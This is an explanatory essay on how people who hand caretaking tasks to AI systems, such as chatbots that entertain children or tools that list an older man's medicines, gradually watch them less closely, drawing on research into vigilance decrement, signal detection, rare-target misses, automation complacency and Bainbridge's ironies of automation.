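# Caretaking capture and the decline of vigilance in people who oversee AI systems

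## What it means to hand a caretaking role to an AI system

People now give AI systems caretaking jobs, such as keeping a child company, watching a patient at night or reminding an older man to take his pills. The person who had the duty before still has it, and must now supervise the AI system as well. That supervision often weakens as the system proves reliable. It might weaken until the human carer holds the role only in name and can no longer notice failure, judge the care independently or take the role back. "Caretaking capture" is a working name for this state, and people who share the worry could reasonably disagree over which cases count.

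A parent has to cook dinner, but her four-year-old wants to keep talking about trains. She opens a voice chatbot on her phone, tells it that her son would like to chat, hands him the phone and goes to the kitchen. Through the door she can hear him talking, and he sounds happy.

YourTango's *Tired Parent Who Let ChatGPT Babysit 4-Year-Old* describes a very similar case, which a parent posted anonymously on Reddit. After 45 minutes of Thomas the Tank Engine, the parent opened ChatGPT, gave the boy the phone and went off to do other things. About two hours later, the parent went to get the phone to text a friend and found the boy still talking to ChatGPT.

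In this example, the parent is the carer, the person who has the duty to look after someone, paid or unpaid, and who answers for it even while an AI system does the work. The boy is the dependant, the one who needs looking after. The parent still owes him oversight, which means watching what the system does, judging it, and stepping in when it goes wrong. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and decides how it talks, whom it is for and what, if anything, to tell parents. Its rules set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission under 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), but small children use it anyway, on their parents' phones. One father who let his four-year-old daughter try the voice tool complained that it did not wait while she worked out what to say, according to Axios' *How ChatGPT is joining family conversations* (2025).

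Care for older people involves much the same groups. *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People* (Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues, 2025) describes worried families who hope to monitor a relative from a distance, care homes short of staff, and technology companies that stand to profit.

### The phases of care

Joan Tronto, a political theorist, and Berenice Fisher divided care into four phases. The division is useful because an AI system can take over one phase without taking over the others. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto (2010) defines "caring about" as recognising that someone needs something, "caring for" as taking responsibility for meeting the need, "care giving" as doing the work, and "care receiving" as evaluating how well the work met the need. *The Capacity to Care* (2026) matches these phases, in order, to the virtues of attentiveness, responsibility, competence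 and responsiveness. The phases form a cycle because carers learn what a person needs next by seeing how that person responds to care.

Different people handled different phases of care long before computers were involved. *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* (Tronto, 2016) describes a man who has to arrange his parents' medical appointments from another city and calls his father's social worker. He is responsible for their care, but someone else does the work of providing it.

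In the kitchen scene, the chatbot keeps the boy company. The parent noticed that he wanted an audience, and she is responsible for him. It is still her job to notice, over the next two hours, whether he is thirsty, overtired, or upset by an answer he misunderstood, but she is no longer in a position to do it.

Physicians feel the split keenly because their licences are at stake. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 US physicians about a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. "It's my license that's on the line, not the AI's," one of them said. Another had testified in a malpractice case where a physician consulted a colleague, departed from professional guidelines and was liable when the patient came to harm. This witness reasoned that a doctor who took advice from an AI tool would be in exactly the same position. These are expectations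 about a prototype, not court rulings, but they affected how the physicians wanted to use the tool. All but one wanted to reach their own decision first and look at the tool's recommendation last.

The law can keep caretakers responsible, but it is much less able to make them notice problems, because people notice a good deal while doing the work. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, give the example of lifting a patient. A robot could raise the patient from the bed at a safe angle and speed and set him down in a wheelchair. But when a nurse does the lifting, the patient also learns to trust the nurse, and patients need that trust to be honest about their symptoms. If a robot does it instead, the nurse still has a duty to know about the symptoms but has one less occasion to hear about them.

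Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think it permissible to give robots the parts of care whose point lies in a result, such as getting the patient safely into the chair, and they allow that a robot's help can sometimes make those parts more ethical. They would keep for humans the part whose value lies in the doing, because they hold that good care requires a moral agent who can take responsibility. Working carers seem to draw the line in roughly the same place. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four kinds of robot. The caregivers were most favourable towards using robots for logistical and physically demanding tasks, and less so for tasks that involve a lot of personal contact. They also raised the need for human oversight without being prompted by a fixed list of answers.

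A carer who hands work to an AI system can remain fully responsible for it in law but feel a little less responsible. In *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, Sim and Choo (2026) argue that AI rearranges who speaks, who decides and who bears moral responsibility. They draw on studies of peer support and of advance care planning, in which patients set out their wishes for future treatment. Their participants worried less about technical accuracy than about the effect on relationships, including whether the system would blur accountability.

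### Three ways of arranging the watch

How much oversight survives depends heavily on where the carer is and what would make her look up.

In some homes the system helps a carer who is present. One father in Axios' report talks to ChatGPT together with his daughters, and when the bot interrupts them he presses the mute button so that they can finish. He has to attend continuously, but this is fairly easy because he is part of the conversation. He hears every answer and can act within a second. In research on child injury, *Stages of development and injury patterns in the early years* divides supervision into attention, proximity and continuity, and describes the ideal as keeping the child within both sight and reach.

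A caregiver who is in the room is nearby but may not be watching. *Injury incidence, determinants, and associated burden among children aged 0–17 years*, a survey of childhood injuries in the Chinese province of Henan, found that a caregiver was present in 54% of cases, and that in 68% of those the caregiver was not watching closely. An adult's presence is therefore a poor stand-in for oversight, though we can't tell how much the inattention contributed to the injuries without knowing how often caregivers watch closely when nothing happens.

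The parent in the kitchen has a looser arrangement, in which the system works and the carer checks at intervals. Parents did this before there were chatbots. *Approaches used by parents to keep their children safe at home*, an interview study of families with children under five, reports a range of supervision, from parents who said they watched "like a hawk" to those who kept an eye out and went to look when things went quiet. Parents also said that cooking and cleaning got in the way. Checking at intervals takes less attention than sitting beside the child, but the carer has to remember to check and then work out from a glance what has happened since the last time.

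A voice chatbot interferes with both. A child talking to one isn't silent, so the parent doesn't get the old cue of silence. In the Reddit case, the parent came back because the phone was missing. A parent who looks round the door sees a contented boy with a phone but learns very little about the previous twenty minutes of conversation.

In the loosest arrangement, the system works on its own and the carer waits for an alarm. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a notification system of this kind for teenagers' accounts. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case, and the company contacts the parents if it finds signs of acute distress. A parent who relies on this need not watch at all until the message arrives, but must then respond quickly to a situation she has not been following. She also needs to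 know what the alarm covers, or she cannot tell what the absence of an alarm means.

Redeker (2026), in *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*, describes an alarm that worked but had limits. Her daughter, then about seven, was playing downstairs when an advertisement offered her an AI friend. The girl tapped download, which sent a request for approval to her mother's phone, and Redeker refused it. The alarm worked because somebody had anticipated downloads and required approval for them. The same settings did not prevent an $80 charge after Redeker forgot to cancel a free trial, and they did not keep the tablets out of the bedrooms. She found all this too much to monitor, but she took the tablets away because of the attempted AI friend download, which the alarm had caught.

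A carer can drift from one arrangement to another without deciding to. She sits beside the child the first time, cooks the second time, and by the end of the month relies on the child to shout for help.

### Minutes, weeks and years

When people say that oversight "declines", they may have any of several processes in mind, and these run at very different speeds.

When people watch for rare signals without a break, they begin to miss more of them, usually within the first half hour. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement. The parent follows her son's conversation closely at first, but by the time the pasta is ready she is no longer taking in the words.

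She is fresh again the next evening, but her opinion of the chatbot carries over, and it improves over weeks in which nothing goes wrong. Quiet evenings are evidence that the chatbot is reliable, so a parent who checks less because of them may be right to. Automation complacency means monitoring a system less than its real failure rate and the stakes call for, and missing failures as a result. A month of good experience is weaker evidence than it feels. If the chatbot goes badly wrong on one evening in a hundred, at random, thirty evenings in a row will still go well about 74% of the time. The chance that all thirty seem fine to her is even higher if she might not notice a bad one.

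Carers may become deskilled over years, losing the ability to do a task or to judge it because a system now does it. Tronto describes how people get better at care by practising it, which suggests that they may get worse when they stop. Workers in women's shelters, for example, become quicker to spot abuse elsewhere. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, takes this idea furthest. He treats caring as a set of skills that last only while people exercise them, and he fears that AI that removes every difficulty will also remove the occasions to exercise them. His argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. A trainee physician in Mansi and colleagues' interviews had a related fear of never developing critical thinking in the first place. An experienced doctor could lose that skill, but a resident who works 60 to 80 hours a week and feels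 what this one called the "temptation to not have to think about things anymore" may never acquire it.

Standards can slip just as slowly. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, in *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, argue that once people accept that technology can "care", they quietly come to expect less of care. If that is right, a carer could stop regarding a failure of care as a failure, even if she kept all her skill.

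It matters which process is at work, because the remedies differ. A break helps a parent who is tired, but not one who has come to trust the system. Discovering a real failure may shake her trust, but it won't restore a skill she has lost. Timescale matters too. Capture develops over longer periods, and a forty-minute experiment can't settle what happens over six months. The Reddit parent who lost track of a child for two hours then noticed, regretted it and could take the phone back, so this was only a lapse. The same parent's fear of never being able to compete with the app is closer to capture, because it is a doubt about taking the role back.

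### Why care is harder to supervise than other work

In most supervised work, careless supervisors find out when they have missed a mistake. A programmer who accepts bad code from an AI system will often see the program break. A pilot who stops watching the autopilot also shares the passengers' danger. Care frequently lacks both safeguards, because the dependant cannot report the failure and the harm falls on the dependant rather than the supervisor.

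Tronto points out that a baby or a patient in a coma will not necessarily tell anyone whether the care helped, so someone has to go back and check. Children who can talk are not much better placed to say. In KSL's *My kid is already using AI, and yours probably is, too*, a paediatrician writes that a six-year-old does not yet have the tools to question a source consistently, or to recognise that something authoritative might be wrong. A child misled by a chatbot therefore has nothing to report, as far as he knows. His good mood is also weak evidence that the care helped. A four-year-old will be happy with a chatbot that never tires of hearing about Thomas the Tank Engine, and Tronto warns against measuring care by customer satisfaction for much this reason.

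Many patients and older people, however, can say what went wrong, and the failure lies with those who do not ask. Tronto considers it a warning sign of bad institutional care when carers exclude the people they look after from judging that care, and she mentions wheelchair users whom others address as if they were children. Teenagers can also speak for themselves, but their parents may not know there is anything to ask about. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) cites a finding that 64% of parents did not know their teenager had used generative AI.

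A physician could lose her licence, which gives her a personal reason to keep checking. A parent has no licence to lose, but she may suffer for life if her child comes to harm. However, she feels none of that suffering during the lapse, when it might have prompted her to check.

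## Vigilance decrement: why attention fails during a long watch

A strong motive to keep checking helps less than one might expect. In the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, describes them as extensively trained and obviously motivated, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

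Mackworth replaced the radar with a kind of clock. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface, one step each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which participants had to report. Shalev reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 per half-hour, so roughly one movement in every 100 to 150 was a skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

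Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly until the end of the second hour. People who took a break recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. He gave one group a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and told them to expect more signals then. This made no difference. Another group had to watch the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came and they were urged to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, attributes the improvement to the interruption rather than the urging. The danger-zone result supports this explanation, because that group was warned without being interrupted and did no better.

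The usual decline is quick but often modest. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that, for stationary signals, the loss was "small in amount" and essentially complete within about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses for moving signals, which would include Mackworth's pointer, partly to tired eyes. He also thought the data were poor because few experimenters had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, which makes it hard to tell how much the watch itself reduced detection.

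### Failing to notice and failing to report

Signal detection theory separates two reasons a person can miss a signal. She may be unable to distinguish it from the background, or she may notice something but decide it isn't worth reporting.

Suppose a father is listening to his baby over an audio monitor and judging how much each noise sounds like distress. Noises of real distress sound worse on average than harmless ones, but both kinds vary, so on a graph they form two overlapping bell curves. His sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. His criterion, written c, is how bad a noise must sound before he gets up, measured from the midpoint between the averages. At c = 0 he gets up whenever a noise sounds more like distress than like a harmless noise, and at a higher c the noise must sound worse before he gets up.

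Distressed noises average d′/2 above the midpoint and harmless ones d′/2 below it. This gives

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. The hit rate is the share of distressed noises that get him out of his chair, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless noises that do.

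| Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 1 | 34% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 73% | 27% |

Early in the evening, with d′ = 2 and c = 0, he responds to 84% of real distress. After several wasted trips upstairs, his criterion rises to 1. He hears as well as before but responds to only 50%. If he also gets worse at distinguishing the noises, so that d′ drops to 1.2, he responds to about 34%.

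Hits fall whether the criterion rises or sensitivity falls, so false alarms help to show what has changed. They fall when only the criterion rises, but go up when only sensitivity falls, from 16% to 27% in the table.

If his criterion has risen, he needs a reason to get up more readily, such as feedback on the cries he missed or a partner who takes half the trips. If his sensitivity has fallen, he needs a clearer monitor or a rest. Urging him to respond to every doubtful noise would raise his hit rate from 34% to 73%, but he would also get up for more than a quarter of the harmless noises, and he probably wouldn't keep that up for long. He may also have stopped listening altogether, in which case something has to interrupt him.

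Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether the decrement comes from a stricter criterion for reporting a signal or from a loss of sensitivity to it. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported a rising criterion with no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor reported a clear loss of sensitivity. According to Klein and Feltmate, both results have survived in some form. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman played sounds to listeners at 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than the ones before it, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in every group, but sensitivity fell only when the sounds came fast and listeners had to rely on memory.

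A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies then found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks. Some of these losses may be artefacts. A watcher who already makes almost no false alarms can't make many fewer, so when her criterion rises, the only visible change is more missed signals, which looks like lost sensitivity. David Thomson and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to spot words for four-legged creatures. They included lures, which were creatures without four legs, to draw more false alarms. When they analysed only the responses to targets and lures, they found that the criterion had risen but sensitivity hadn't fallen.

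Klein and Feltmate think this doesn't show that sensitivity never falls. But a rising criterion is the more dependable finding, and in some recent analyses, lapses, or periods when people weren't attending, account for much of the rest of the decline. A carer listening for occasional noises in a quiet house has a slow task, so her main risks are probably a rising criterion and lapses.

### Rival explanations

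Many researchers think attention declines during a watch because watching uses up a limited mental resource. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence, the best of which is that harder tasks produce a steeper decline, especially in people who are short of sleep. Fast recovery is hard to explain this way. Mackworth's participants improved as soon as they received a telephone message, which wouldn't obviously replenish a mental resource. One proposed explanation is that the brain holds a reserve of glycogen, a stored form of glucose, that it can draw on in short bursts when a task seems worth the effort. Hemmerich and colleagues say this needs more evidence.

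The boredom theory holds that attention fails because the task demands too little rather than too much. Monotony lets the mind wander, and people miss signals. People do report more stray thoughts as a task goes on, and in some experiments they perform better when given a second task. The resource theory has trouble explaining these findings, but boredom doesn't easily explain why performance declines more steeply on harder tasks. One study found a marked decline at both low and high mental load and none in between, which would reconcile the two theories, but the result hasn't always been replicated.

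According to the opportunity-cost theory, people watching a screen weigh the value of continuing against the value of doing something else, often without being aware of it, and adjust their effort accordingly. The best evidence is that offering a reward during a watch improves performance, which shouldn't happen if people have exhausted their capacity for attention. But the improvement is brief. The theory also doesn't easily explain why lifeguards, whose alternatives are trivial compared with a drowning, get markedly worse within ten minutes, as Sharpe and Tyndall report in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*. A defender could reply that watching seems less valuable with every uneventful minute, whatever the real stakes. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if its defenders can assume whatever perceived value fits the result.

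The rising criterion may also have a more ordinary explanation. Experimenters often give people a short practice with frequent signals, then start a watch in which signals are rare. People begin by expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn the true rate. In 1978, A. Craig examined 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation. If he was right, part of the decrement comes from people learning how rare the signals are.

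Klein and Feltmate expect that no single theory will fully explain the vigilance decrement, since each explains some of the data and several causes can operate at once. A single countermeasure is therefore unlikely to be enough for a carer.

### Rare signals

Learning that signals are rare can be dangerous in an airport or a cancer clinic, where screeners look for rare but serious things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, and the miss rate rose four-fold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports. Later researchers called this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in some laboratory studies, untrained searchers miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10%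 of images or fewer.

Unlike the vigilance decrement, the effect doesn't depend on a long watch or a brief signal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments used brief signals, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A written AI answer also stays on the screen, but a parent who misses what a voice chatbot said to her son can check it only if she can find a transcript.

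Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that searchers fall into the habit of answering too fast, and that they miss far fewer rare targets when they can correct their answers. That explanation seems incomplete, because *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers also miss targets more often when they are rare, and that most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

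Suppose a person reads every reply from an AI system that goes badly wrong once in a thousand replies, and her sensitivity is 2. With her criterion at 0, she would catch 84% of the failures but raise about 160 false alarms for every failure that occurred. Moving her criterion to 1 would reduce the false alarms to about 23, but she would catch only half of the failures. To make as few mistakes as possible, she should set her criterion at about 3.5. She would then be right about 99.9% of the time but catch fewer than 1% of the failures.

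Keeping the criterion at 0 makes sense only if a miss is about a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true in the care of a child or a patient. But false alarms take up the carer's own time, while the dependant bears most of the harm from a miss, so the carer's criterion is likely to settle too high. Incentives might not fix this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards weaken the low-prevalence effect, but that prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted.

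The closest real figures come from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from the game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If our reader did no better, she would miss 73 of the 100 failures in 100,000 replies.

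The comparison is loose. The players regularly found more common items, which gave them a reason to keep looking, whereas someone who reads 20 replies a day would meet a failure about once in seven weeks. But a chatbot's worst answers may be much easier to spot than a well-hidden object. The 27% is better treated as a reason for concern than as a prediction of how well people reviewing chatbot replies would perform.

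### How far the laboratory results carry over

Peter Hancock has called the decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. He thinks experimenters produce it by imposing a pointless vigil on people who never chose it. Some evidence from real work supports him. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readers whose sensitivity did not decline with time on the task. They suggest that the high stakes may be a reason, but mammograms also stay on the screen, which may matter as much. In one older series of experiments, people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours showed little or no decrement, though they missed many signals throughout.

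But Hancock's criticism can't be the whole explanation. The radar operators were missing submarines before anyone simulated their job in a laboratory, and studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring have found similar declines. The decrement is real, but its size and speed depend heavily on the task.

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect vigilance is impossible for human beings. They are surely right, but a carer only needs to notice a problem while there is still time to act, which doesn't require perfect vigilance. Part of their evidence is that attention strengthens and weakens several times a second, but a dip that short can't explain how someone misses a child who has been crying for a minute. They also cite lifeguards whose vigilance declines within 10 minutes and industrial operators who can keep direct control of a process for up to 45 minutes. If both figures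 are right, they suggest that the limit varies with the work. Sharpe and Tyndall say that elite soldiers and experienced meditators, who can stay attentive for unusually long periods, have only learned to manage attention well, but that may be enough in practice.

In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) report declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. They misread the effect sizes, often above 0.70 on a measure called partial eta squared, as showing that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. The measure leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other causes. When a study tests the same people repeatedly, that includes the steady differences between them. A small drop that nearly everyone shows can therefore produce a very high value. Some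 of their other evidence, such as radiologists after a night shift and sailors who sleep badly, concerns tiredness over many hours or days, which a half-hour break wouldn't cure.

Sharpe and colleagues admit that the evidence doesn't settle whether attention has a hard limit, and that caffeine and the drug modafinil can substantially reduce the decrement. Their practical advice doesn't depend on a hard limit, because the decline in the lifeguard studies is reason enough to avoid designing a job that relies on one person's unbroken attention. They think that waiting passively for a machine's rare failures is about the worst job a person could be given, and that AI tools are creating more such jobs in radiology and intensive care.

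Most carers don't watch continuously, though. A mother who glances at a video baby monitor twice an hour isn't showing a vigilance decrement when she misses something between glances, because she wasn't watching at the time. Her chance of seeing a problem depends on how long it stays visible and how often she looks. If it shows on the screen for five minutes, she has a one in six chance of seeing it when she looks every thirty minutes and a one in twelve chance when she looks once an hour, however attentive she is.

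The low-prevalence effect could still cause the mother to miss a problem. She has seen a sleeping baby on that screen hundreds of times, so she may glance at something slightly wrong and see a sleeping baby again. The vigilance decrement itself is a danger for people who have to keep watching, such as a hospital worker who monitors patients by camera all night or someone who follows an AI agent's work live for an hour. Their detection rate should fall as the watch goes on and recover after a break. If the mother has gone from checking twice an hour to twice a night over several months, the more likely cause is growing trust in the monitor.

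## Automation complacency: why reliable systems are watched less

If the mother's growing trust in the monitor is well founded, she isn't complacent for looking less often. Most research on complacency comes from aviation, because pilots supervised automatic systems long before parents did.

### The cockpit experiment

In 1976 the coding manual for NASA's database of aviation incidents defined complacency as self-satisfaction that leads people to stop watching because they wrongly assume all is well. Investigators used the label often, but an early attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory failed. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a 1989 study by Thackray and Touchstone in which people directed simulated air traffic with the help of an automated adviser. The adviser failed once early in a two-hour session and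 once late. People reacted faster to the late failure, though they should have reacted more slowly if trust had made them careless.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, suspected that those participants had too little else to do. They had 40 people do three tasks at once in a flight simulation, over four 30-minute sessions. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, moved fuel between tanks to keep the main ones at the right level, and supervised an automated system that monitored the aircraft for faults.

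*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier version with 24 people. The simulated aircraft had four gauges, and 16 times in every ten minutes a pointer shifted from its normal position. When the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

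For half the participants, the automation's reliability never changed. It always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some of them and 9 (56.25%) for the others. For the remaining participants, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes, so the constant and variable groups had equally reliable automation on average.

In the 1993 experiment, people with constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes. The 1992 experiment found a similar gap. After the first 40 minutes, people with variable automation were catching more than 80% of its failures, while the detection rate in the constant group stayed low. The experimenters then switched the automation off without warning for the last 20 minutes. People in the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

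In the 1992 study, when a system's reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference to how well people caught the faults the system missed. People whose system missed seven faults every ten minutes did about as badly as people whose system missed two. This doesn't fit well with the simple idea that people watch a system less the more reliable it is. Whether reliability stayed constant seems to have mattered more than how high it was, at least between these two levels.

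Having other tasks to do also mattered. When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task in 1993, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of whether reliability was constant or variable. This also fits the 1989 result.

The researchers borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form an impression of something when they first meet it and don't reconsider while it keeps behaving the same way. Automation whose reliability changes every ten minutes keeps giving them reasons to reconsider. A simpler explanation may be enough, because *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model that reproduces both the basic effect and the benefit of variable reliability. Models of this type learn by adjusting the links between simple units and contain nothing like self-satisfaction.

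People might also miss faults simply because the gauges are out of the way. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in 1997 by moving the gauges to the centre of the screen. According to Prinzel, people with constant automation still monitored it poorly. A parent who moves the baby monitor to the kitchen counter may therefore not watch it much more closely.

The experimenters caused some of the neglect. In 1992 they told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the computer would monitor the gauges, though they added that it was imperfect and needed supervision. But both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between them. The constant group also didn't make up for its missed faults by steering or managing fuel better.

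The experiment's implications are less clear for a system that fails once a year, because even the better automation missed a fault every five minutes and the whole experiment took two hours. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also be a problem with automation that is at least 99% reliable, but the experiment didn't test that.

Still, a carer's situation usually resembles the version with three tasks. A mother who did nothing but listen to her son's chatbot would probably catch most of what went wrong, but she gave him the phone because she had to cook.

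### Complacency and automation bias

A night nurse has twelve patients, one of whom has a bed sensor that alerts her if he gets up. It has always worked, so she no longer looks in on him. One night the cable comes loose, and he lies on the floor for an hour. This is complacency, because she could have seen him from the door but didn't look.

A woman starts a new antibiotic on Monday, and the leaflet says to call a doctor about any rash. Her son notices a rash on her arm and describes it to a medical chatbot. The chatbot says the heat caused it, so he buys her a cooling cream. This is automation bias because the son, though he was paying attention to his mother, accepted the chatbot's answer instead of looking for evidence himself.

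*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on both problems and concludes that they overlap, with attention central to each. Busy people give less attention to whatever the system seems to be handling. Usually nothing bad happens, which encourages them to give it even less next time. The nurse gives too little attention to the patient himself, and the son to the leaflet that would have contradicted the advice.

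Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them (errors of omission). The nurse's lapse could also count as an error of omission, if she took the sensor's silence as evidence that her patient was in bed. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish automation bias from complacency by how the system fails. They let people get used to an aid that worked correctly, then had it give either wrong advice, to test for automation bias, or no advice, to test for complacency.

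Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. A hospital will therefore probably gain little by reminding its nurses not to trust the sensor too much.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Ten years before the cockpit experiment, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers create much of this trouble by the way they divide work between people and machines. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

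1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. People must then monitor the system and take over when it fails.
2. People lose skills they don't use. Their timing gets worse, and they find it harder to recall what they once knew about the process.
3. To take over, a person must also know what has been happening. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency doesn't allow for that.
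4. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so the job then requires more skill than usual.
5. People can't keep watching effectively for events that hardly ever happen, so designers add an alarm. Somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails, and people don't watch an alarm closely when it has worked for years.
6. Designers chose the system because it makes these decisions better or faster than a person. A person therefore can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.
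7. Automation therefore leaves people with a job that they could do properly only if they were still running the process themselves.

Bainbridge drew a further irony from this. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

Her worry about alarms proved justified in 1987, when a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats on the wings. They had not used the checklist that would have caught the mistake, and the warning system wasn't working. Prinzel reports that 154 people died and one survived.

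Bainbridge overstates the limits of attention. She cites Mackworth's experiments to argue that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible", but his volunteers could still do the job after half an hour, though less well.

The other premises apply more to some kinds of care than to others. A parent who takes a phone back from a four-year-old needs no special skill and can usually tell whether an answer is suitable for him. A nurse who takes over from a pump that adjusted a patient's insulin all night is in much the position Bainbridge describes. She needs to know what the pump did and why, and she may not have calculated a dose herself for months.

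Some people also take control from the machine instead of leaving it alone. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She thought the operators valued their skill partly because it gave them confidence that they could take over. A carer who enjoys the work may hold on to it for similar reasons.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to training and procedures. Designers often treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, but their solutions depend on that variation. A nurse who checks on a patient because he was unusually quiet at supper departs from her schedule, and she may find something that no sensor measures.

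### When checking less is correct

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect a signal. A person with several things to watch has to look away from each of them some of the time, so she will miss some of what happens even if she divides her attention perfectly.

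A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. Researchers need to work out how often an ideal observer would have checked, then show that the real observer checked less often. The cockpit experiment measured how many failures people caught, not how often they checked.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard. It assigns penalties to the ways people might divide their attention in a flight simulation, finds the strategy with the lowest penalty, and compares it with how earlier participants behaved. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation used a strategy with a higher penalty, so they monitored badly by this standard. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. These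 results depend on the penalties the model assumes, but they suggest that poor monitoring can have causes other than growing trust.

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a carer. A check is worth making when

p × h × L > k

where p is the chance that the system has failed, h is the chance that the check would catch the failure, L is the loss that catching it would avoid, and k is the cost of the check.

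Suppose an AI system prepares a daily list of an older man's medicines, and his daughter can check it against his prescriptions. She would catch 80% of mistakes, an uncaught mistake does $10,000 of harm on average, and the check takes time that she values at $3. If one list in 1,000 contains a mistake, the check is worth 0.001 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $8, so she should do it. If one list in 10,000 contains a mistake, the check is worth only 80 cents, so she should skip it.

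The break-even point is about one mistake in 2,700 lists. If the system makes mistakes less often than that, she can stop checking without being complacent.

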